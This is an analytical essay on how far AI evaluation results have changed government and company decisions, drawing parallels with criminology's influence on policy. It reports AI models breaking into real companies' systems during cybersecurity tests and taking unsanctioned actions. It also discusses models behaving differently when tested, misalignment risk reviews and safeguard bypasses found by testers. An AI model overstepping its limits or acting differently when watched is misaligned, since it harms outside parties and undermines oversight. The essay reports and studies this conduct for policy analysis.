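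Department heads are the clearest match. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, June 2026) named the officials with the most influence over AI policy. Lutnick had signed the letter that led Anthropic to take down two models. Bessent had no direct responsibility for AI testing, but Amazon went to him with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's work. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also helped reopen communication with Anthropic because of Bessent's worries about what Mythos might do to the financial sector.

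Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross hadn't acted urgently enough, although a White House spokeswoman said they were working closely together. The dispute resembles those in Rock's studies, where each department protected its own territory. The people also change quickly, so a list of approvers made in the spring would have needed correcting by the autumn. Two of the president's main AI advisers had left or were about to leave by the end of June, and in October Trump gave the job of coordinating federal AI work to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

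American departments can act alone more easily than the three British departments in Rock's history, which had to agree on proposals about victims. In June, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. It was controlling a product's release, not hiding evidence. It isn't publicly clear how many other officials had to agree.

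Cairncross both helped decide what CAISI could publish and helped shape the government's policy on frontier models. When one person does both, it is hard to tell whether a finding had no effect because nobody heard about it or because the person who heard about it already opposed the policy it supported. The influence of Rock's judges and police chiefs was easier to see because they could obstruct a proposal even after the research supporting it was public.

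Like chief constables, the heads of AI companies run the organisations that would have to carry out most policies in their field, and officials depend on their knowledge and cooperation. But no American official can dismiss the head of OpenAI the way a police and crime commissioner can dismiss a chief constable. Developers also sell the product that a policy might restrict, so they could lose billions of dollars, more than a police force usually has at stake in a new patrol scheme.

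Members of Congress have so far had less influence over the testing arrangements. Budd, a Republican, asked for CAISI's research, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the decision to hide the framework. That looks like the cross-party support Rock thought a policy needed, but the White House didn't need their votes because it had set up the arrangements through an executive order and voluntary agreements. To make testing compulsory, it would need Congress to pass a law.

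### What the courts did for Anthropic

Judges are the least convincing parallel between criminology and AI policy. In Rock's history, senior judges opposed formal rights for victims while the government was still working out its policy, and ministers changed the policy. American judges usually get involved in AI policy only after the government has acted and someone has sued.

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

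Anthropic's lawsuits over being designated a supply chain risk produced opposite results, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

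The courts were therefore gatekeepers but not approvers, because they could overturn the Pentagon's actions but the Pentagon didn't need their consent in advance. Anthropic carried the designation for months before the courts ruled. They reportedly based their decisions on free speech and national security powers, not on the results of any evaluation. A court could accept that a model had passed every safety test and still uphold a restriction on its developer.

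Judges might affect AI policy more through cases they haven't decided yet. Officials who expect a lawsuit may write a policy more carefully, or avoid one they think a court would overturn, although there is no public evidence that this shaped the testing framework. In Protect Democracy's case, a judge could order agencies to release more of the blacked-out pages. That would let outsiders read the rules for testing AI models, but the White House could keep using the same rules.

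## When have evaluation results changed a government or company decision?

Evaluation results have led developers to fix products and limit releases, but they have hardly ever led a government to impose a binding rule. In December 2026, they contributed to an urgent public warning from American security agencies.

### What happened to 211 worrying findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count how often developers and governments act on the risks that outsiders find. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

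The researchers picked out 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers. They used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a possible hazard. These are public documents in which companies list the dangers they promise to watch for, so a developer can't easily call a finding about one of those dangers trivial.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a public statement in which the company credited the finding for a specific and proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%).

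Governments did little better. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

Casper and his colleagues started with the findings and then looked for their consequences, so their count, unlike criminology's case histories, includes results that everyone ignored.

The 86% may overstate how often developers neglected findings, because a developer that quietly repaired a model, or announced the repair without mentioning the evaluators, would count as not having responded. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. Developers had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026, and the sample leaves out problems that testers reported only in private.

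The count could also overstate the effect of evaluations, because a company may credit an evaluator for a change it was already planning, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The researchers conclude, with suitable caution, that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. They also think AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in medicine or transport. That is plausible, but their count doesn't test it, because AI has had few such procedures to study.

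### Repairs and limited releases

The clearest successes are cases where a company fixed flaws that testers had found. In 2025 testers at CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes.

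The testers' findings almost certainly led to these repairs, since OpenAI credited the testers and the changes addressed the flaws they had found. But OpenAI chose to publicize this case, and a company would rather publicize a one-day repair than one that took six months, so it is a poor guide to how quickly developers usually respond.

Limiting a release is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than fixing a bug. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had already set out its thresholds in a public framework, which makes it likely that the result caused the restriction.

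A cautious release suited OpenAI for other reasons too. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were acceptably safe. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems in July, so a careless launch would have been hard to defend. OpenAI still planned to release the rest of Astra widely.

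### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

The strongest official response so far followed a discovery about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers, but a powerful quantum computer might solve some of them. Since 2024 NIST has been issuing post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

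In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and that the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so neither required a government decision.

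The next discoveries were more serious. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public.

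*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies took their concerns to the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, and describes private talks that had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. According to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had held back such work since October, and Google's cryptography research had practically stopped in November.

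On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

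The NSA cited the discoveries, so they almost certainly caused the warning, or at least its timing. VandeHei adds that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The discoveries deserve less credit for the migration as a whole, because they gave officials a better argument for a change that was already under way. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. New national security purchases already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and Google had chosen 2029 as its target in March.

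Someone judging only by dates could have credited the wrong research for the NSA's warning. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards two days earlier, and Otto connected the warning with that research. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then told journalists that the warning concerned a different discovery, which affected algorithms already in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

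Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels and accepted that it was new and valid, but didn't change its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines weren't optional. He said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, so British officials may have felt less need to hurry.

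The pause in research was a bigger step than the warning because it restricted what companies did with their own models. The NSA may go further. Reuters' sources say it is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and arrangements for the agency to see any significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

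Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the similar point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause, which could give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions.

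The NSA breaks codes, so it isn't a neutral judge of the question. It may want a weakness fixed in the United States without other countries learning about it.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

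Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google each confirmed a break-in too, and Google's model entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

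These evaluation results are unusual because the tests themselves did the damage. When a model has broken into a real company, an official can't object that a practice network doesn't resemble one. The incidents were also public, and several developers had them within a few weeks, so nobody could blame them on one careless firm.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. The signatories of a late-August letter about AI and cyber defence expected more attacks but stressed that AI was also giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

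The two main American responses were the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI and the voluntary safety accord of 29 September. The break-ins probably influenced the investigation, though the FTC may have had other reasons for it. The accord's requirement that companies monitor their models fits the summer's failures quite well, but no public record explains why the signatories chose it.

Neither response created a new legal duty, and by early December no government appears to have made a binding rule because of the break-ins. Such a rule would have had to restrict how companies test or use their models, but the administration had built its policy on voluntary cooperation.

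### The GAO's test of chatbot safeguards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes and other matters for Congress. On 18 November, Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks.

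On paper, few AI findings have been better placed to influence policy than this one. It covered products from four competing developers, and it came from an office that sold no AI products and didn't need to please any developer. It went to Congress, which can pass laws, hold hearings and demand explanations.

No developer or government body seems to have publicly announced a change because of it by early December, but two or three weeks is too short to conclude much from that. The developers may have tightened their safeguards without saying so, in which case a count like Casper's would show no response. Congress also works slowly. By the GAO's own figures, federal agencies have in recent years carried out 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years. Private developers aren't used to answering to the GAO, and it can't order them to do anything.

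Legislators who want to use the finding will need to know how much the chatbots added to what the investigators could have found elsewhere. They could also ask each company to report what it changed and then have the GAO repeat the test.

### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and be able to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad enough evaluation result could have made a release illegal.

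Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in a risky setting. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence, and asked experts including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to help.

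*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, drew on developers' own tests and concluded that evidence of some serious risks had grown since the March draft, including the risk that models could help novices with biological weapons. In May, for instance, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because its evaluators couldn't rule out that kind of help. The report took no position on any particular bill, but recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and an incident reporting system.

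Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, in progress. In July he expanded it to require published safety plans and incident reports, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The governor's office said the law built on the experts' recommendations.

SB 53 is one of the better-documented cases of evaluation results contributing to a law. Developers ran tests, experts cited the results, a legislator rewrote the bill to follow the experts, and Governor Newsom gave their report as a reason for signing it. But the evidence doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. One of his main objections to SB 1047 was that it concentrated on the largest models, and SB 53 does too.

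The bigger difference is that SB 53 requires developers to disclose more but doesn't forbid a dangerous release or require outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. This resembles the history of victims' rights in England that Rock describes, in which the government kept the subject of the reform but dropped the parts that powerful people disliked. The experts' evidence probably influenced which duties went into the law, but the need for approval limited how strong those duties could be.

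### Britain's missing AI law

Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since 2023 and has published more about them than any other government testing body. Britain still did not get a law early, which suggests that good evidence inside government is not enough to produce one.

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Parliament still hadn't passed a dedicated AI law by December 2026, and Andy Burnham's government now wants international principles first.

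Ministers promised the law before AISI had produced most of its results, then delayed it for diplomatic and economic reasons that those results didn't address. Nothing suggests that ministers doubted AISI's competence.

AISI's results don't all support passing a law either. In its 2025 trends report, AISI said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, which supports the case for regulation. But it also compared two models released six months apart, and finding a general way round the safeguards took about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. A minister could reasonably take that as a sign that voluntary testing was working. By helping developers fix their models without a law, AISI may even have made a law seem less urgent.

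It is hard to prove why a government didn't act, because there is no single decision to examine. We can say only that three years of testing didn't overcome the reasons for delay.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases by how technical the question was, whether a visible incident came first, and whether the finding suited the people who received it. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

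| Case | Mainly technical? | Visible incident first? | Suited the recipient? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Yes | No | Yes | OpenAI fixed them within a day |
| Astra's hacking ability | Partly | Yes, the July break-in | Partly | OpenAI limited access |
| Encryption weaknesses | Mostly | No | Yes | A public warning and a pause in research |
| Break-ins during tests | Partly | The incidents were the finding | No | An investigation and a voluntary accord |
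| GAO's test of safeguards | Partly | No | Not obviously | Nothing visible by early December |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, once the bill was milder | A disclosure law |
| British AI law | No | Not until 2026 | No | No law |

Visible incidents made less difference than Tonry's idea of windows would suggest. The encryption warning came without a prior public attack, and a summer of break-ins produced no binding rule. The break-ins may have been too mild to open a window, since nobody reported any injuries. American boot camps, by comparison, lost their political support only after young people had died in them.

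Evidence on technical questions had more effect, as Tonry would expect. OpenAI could repair a flaw, and network operators can replace an algorithm, without anyone first settling how dangerous AI is in general. But the GAO's finding about a chatbot's safeguards had no visible effect in its first weeks, even though whether safeguards work is also largely a technical question. The encryption case became much less technical when the NSA began to consider who should be allowed to do the research.

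The pattern that best fits these cases is that recipients acted on findings that suited them, as in American policing. The NSA was already promoting post-quantum cryptography, and Newsom could sign a law to obtain evidence without stopping any company's product. But this explanation is also the easiest to adjust after the fact. If the NSA had kept quiet about the encryption weaknesses, we could have said that silence suited an agency that breaks codes. Here we have some independent evidence of what officials wanted, because the 2030 deadline had been public for months before the warning.

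Even so, seven cases can't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. A technical repair usually suits its recipient because it is cheap and doesn't require anyone to give up a policy. To find out which feature mattered, researchers would need cases in which cheap repairs were unwelcome or expensive restrictions were popular.

### Results that stay out of sight

All of these cases became public, and there may be many others that didn't. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but doesn't identify the models or describe the test results. If he is right, evaluations have already changed several releases that a count of public cases would miss.

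Outsiders can't easily check whether evaluation results changed a decision, because the government's tests are classified. When a developer delays a launch, outsiders can't tell whether the model did badly on those tests, was never given them, or wasn't ready for release.

Findings that change nothing often go unreported. If a tester reports a problem and the developer releases the model unchanged, neither has a strong reason to publicize it, and journalists have little to report. Casper and his colleagues found some of these cases by starting from published reports, but they couldn't include warnings that existed only in emails.

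The missing cases probably aren't random. Anthropic could publish its July attacks because they didn't threaten any systems in use, but it withheld later attacks because they threatened systems that were. When a result is very dangerous, officials have more reason both to act on it and to keep it secret, so public records may miss some of the cases where evaluations mattered most. A survey of those records on 1 December would have found no official response to the weaknesses in current encryption, although Anthropic had by then paused its research for nearly two months.

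## Is weak evidence a better explanation than gatekeepers?

Officials may do nothing about a finding because someone powerful dislikes what it implies, or because it doesn't tell them enough. In the second case, nobody has blocked the finding, and better research would help more than better access to ministers. Rock is known for the first explanation, but he gave some support to the second in the same essay.

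### What criminologists had to offer

Rock recalls that a home secretary visited the London School of Economics and asked a group of criminologists which of their field's achievements he should heed, and nobody answered. Sir Cyril Phillips, who chaired a royal commission on criminal procedure, had earlier asked the same group a similar question and got a similar response. Rock concedes that a different group, or a later one, might have found something to say.

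He thinks Lynn McDonald's 1976 claim still holds, that criminology has been good at debunking claims but not at establishing them. Criminologists didn't foresee even the large fall in crime across the developed world in the 1990s. Some of their ideas also turned out badly. For a long time scholars neglected victims, and many dismissed the fear of crime as a moral panic. Ministers who listened more closely would have heard those ideas too.

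A refutation can stop a minister from funding something that doesn't work, but it is less useful when the minister has to do something about burglary by the spring. Refutations can also be wrong. Later research largely overturned McDonald's example, a literature concluding that rehabilitation programmes do not rehabilitate, so a home secretary who had closed every programme because of it would have made a mistake.

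Still, weak evidence is a poor explanation for much of criminology's trouble influencing policy. The Home Office took research more seriously in the 1970s, when the field had little positive to offer by McDonald's account, than at the end of the century, when the field knew more. Legislators had decades of fairly consistent findings on mandatory sentences but mostly left the laws unchanged.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

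AI safety researchers have a harder job, because they are trying to judge the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

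In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It thought severe misalignment that it had missed was very unlikely to affect everything a model did, and it judged the expected harm to be low from a kind that appeared only in certain situations. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model that tried to cause harm. Anthropic listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed.

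METR, the outside evaluator, published its assessment on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

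The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

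If Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, a low rating from those methods is weak reassurance. But an official who read only the ratings would see that Anthropic and the outside reviewer agreed, and might reasonably move on.

METR had earlier accepted a conclusion but not the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people in the company used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

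METR then got much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

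So outsiders have weak evidence partly because a gatekeeper removed the better evidence. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and the researchers at both organisations who had seen it were still very uncertain. A minister with access to everything would probably be uncertain too.

### Why a test may not show how a model behaves in use

Test conditions usually differ from ordinary use, often deliberately. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate can't be applied to customers' tasks, because AISI ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. An official would learn more about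 ordinary use from a test with the safeguards on, but less about what could happen if a criminal got round them.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, as a police officer might with a researcher in the back of the car. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model can also mistake a real target for a test, as in the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, where the models' instructions described a simulation. A model that attacks a company it believes is fake hasn't shown that it would knowingly attack a real one, although it may have been reckless in ignoring signs that the company was real.

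Cotra (2026) points out another difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Developers report scores on various tests of alignment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works with METR, though she was giving her own views. She calls the science of how humans might lose control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled methods of measurement. She also considers companies' claims about this risk too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so she thinks evaluators should put less effort into checking claims and more into producing evidence that other scientists can examine.

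Small tests also can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all 43 runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, because a model that fails 7% of the time will get through 43 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, testers would need about three million clean runs to be similarly confident that the rate was below one in a million. Even at one in a million, a model used a billion times a day would fail a thousand times daily.

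Developers can miss failures that are already in their own records. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The wider search found no further cases as serious. A regulator relying on Anthropic's reports could hardly have learned of the January break-in before Anthropic noticed it seven months later.

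These problems weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can do so at least under those conditions, but if it fails, it may have lacked the ability, been given poor tools by the testers, or held back. McDonald's remark about criminology therefore fits AI evaluation rather well, since testers can discredit a claim that a model is safe much more easily than they can establish one.

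### How quickly results go out of date

METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody did anything wrong, and three months is fast by academic standards. Criminologists can take much longer because people and street corners change slowly, so a study of police patrols from 1989 can still help a police chief today.

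Reassuring results also go out of date faster than alarming ones. If this year's model can find weaknesses in software, next year's almost certainly can too, but next year's might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon even if this year's can't. METR's agreement with Anthropic rested mainly on the limits of what the July models could do, so a more capable model could remove that reassurance.

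Tests also become less useful as models improve. By August, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

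An official who waits for firmer evidence about a model may therefore get it only after the developer has replaced that model. The same can happen with each new model, so the official may wait indefinitely.

### How much evidence should policy wait for?

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help to produce evidence. Its twenty authors included Fei-Fei Li, who had helped write California's expert report. They thought policy makers should look for ways to settle expert disagreements about a type of risk sooner. Their suggestions included encouraging tests before release, making developers disclose more about safety, watching for harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

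Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that policy also reflects institutions, elections, the media, economic concerns and the interests of those affected, which is close to what Rock and Tonry had said about crime. They hoped that scientific consensus would help, including consensus about what remains uncertain. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says in its account of the article that governments should support serious attempts to form a consensus, despite striking divisions among AI researchers.

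Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned about this kind of language in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They said that evidence is irreplaceable, but that governments will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study if they demand too much evidence before regulating. They also pointed out that industries have used the demand for evidence to buy time, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. They therefore wanted the first AI regulations to make evidence easier to get, and listed 15 goals, such as registering models, having independent assessors examine them and protecting whistleblowers.

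The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. AI developers have published a good deal of alarming evidence about their own products, and the uncertainty METR describes is real rather than invented by a public relations firm. But the incentive is similar. A company that controls most of the evidence about its product, and loses money if governments restrict that product, has a reason to prefer a high standard of proof.

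Both groups want governments to make developers more open before all the risks are clear, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. California's SB 53 is roughly the kind of law both recommend. They offer less help with the harder choice of whether to hold back a model when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". In the February 2026 second edition, the experts explained that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policy makers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

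Criminology has a good example of the danger of acting on weak evidence. American states wrote mandatory arrest laws after one experiment in Minneapolis and kept them when the replications disagreed. It has no real equivalent of the danger of waiting too long, because a city that waited five years for better research on domestic violence could still have acted afterwards. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, governments might not get another chance to use what they had learned.

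The first edition of the report described two ways to ease the dilemma. A developer or government can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which precaution, or a rule can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The second puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as the FDA does with drug companies. The first is less burdensome but depends on who decides whether the trigger has been reached. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold meant to give early warning, so even an agreed threshold can leave room for argument.

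### How to tell the explanations apart

If weak evidence were the main reason for inaction, officials would usually act on strong findings and rarely on weak ones. Testing this requires cases where a strong finding displeases the approvers or a weak one pleases them. Criminology has both. Boot camps long outlasted the strong evidence against them, while mandatory arrest laws had weak support that approvers welcomed.

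The AI record is more favourable to the weak-evidence explanation. Experts could check the encryption discoveries mathematically, and officials acted on them. The evidence about misalignment is much more open to interpretation, and no government has made a binding rule because of it. But the encryption findings also suited the NSA, so this contrast gives the explanation only limited support. AISI's finding that it could get round the safeguards of every system it had tested is a better test, because AISI had repeated the result across many models. Britain still has no AI law, but a minister could fully accept the finding and still doubt that a law would fix the problem.

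Weak evidence doesn't always prevent action. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 even though its evaluators hadn't shown that the model would help anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had already committed to treating such doubt as a reason for more protection, so an inconclusive result was enough. A company without that commitment could have used the same result to justify doing nothing.

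Officials' actions after they complain about the evidence also help show whether they are sincere, since someone who finds it too weak should want more. Governor Newsom's request for an expert study after his veto looks sincere, whatever else influenced him, but Governor Wilson's veto of a study of the three strikes law does not. The White House's decision to stop CAISI publishing is harder to interpret, because officials may have been getting better evidence in private while everyone else got less.

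A proper test would need people to grade the strength of each finding without knowing what happened next. Someone else would list the approvers and record what they wanted before the finding came out. The test could reasonably start with the 211 adverse findings that Casper and his colleagues collected in their later study. If strong findings got a response more often than weak ones when the approvers' wishes were similar, weak evidence would explain much of the lack of response. If the response followed the approvers' wishes whatever the grade, Rock would be right. The graders would have to use the version of each finding that officials received, because someone who read only Anthropic's public report would think better of the company's monitoring than METR did.
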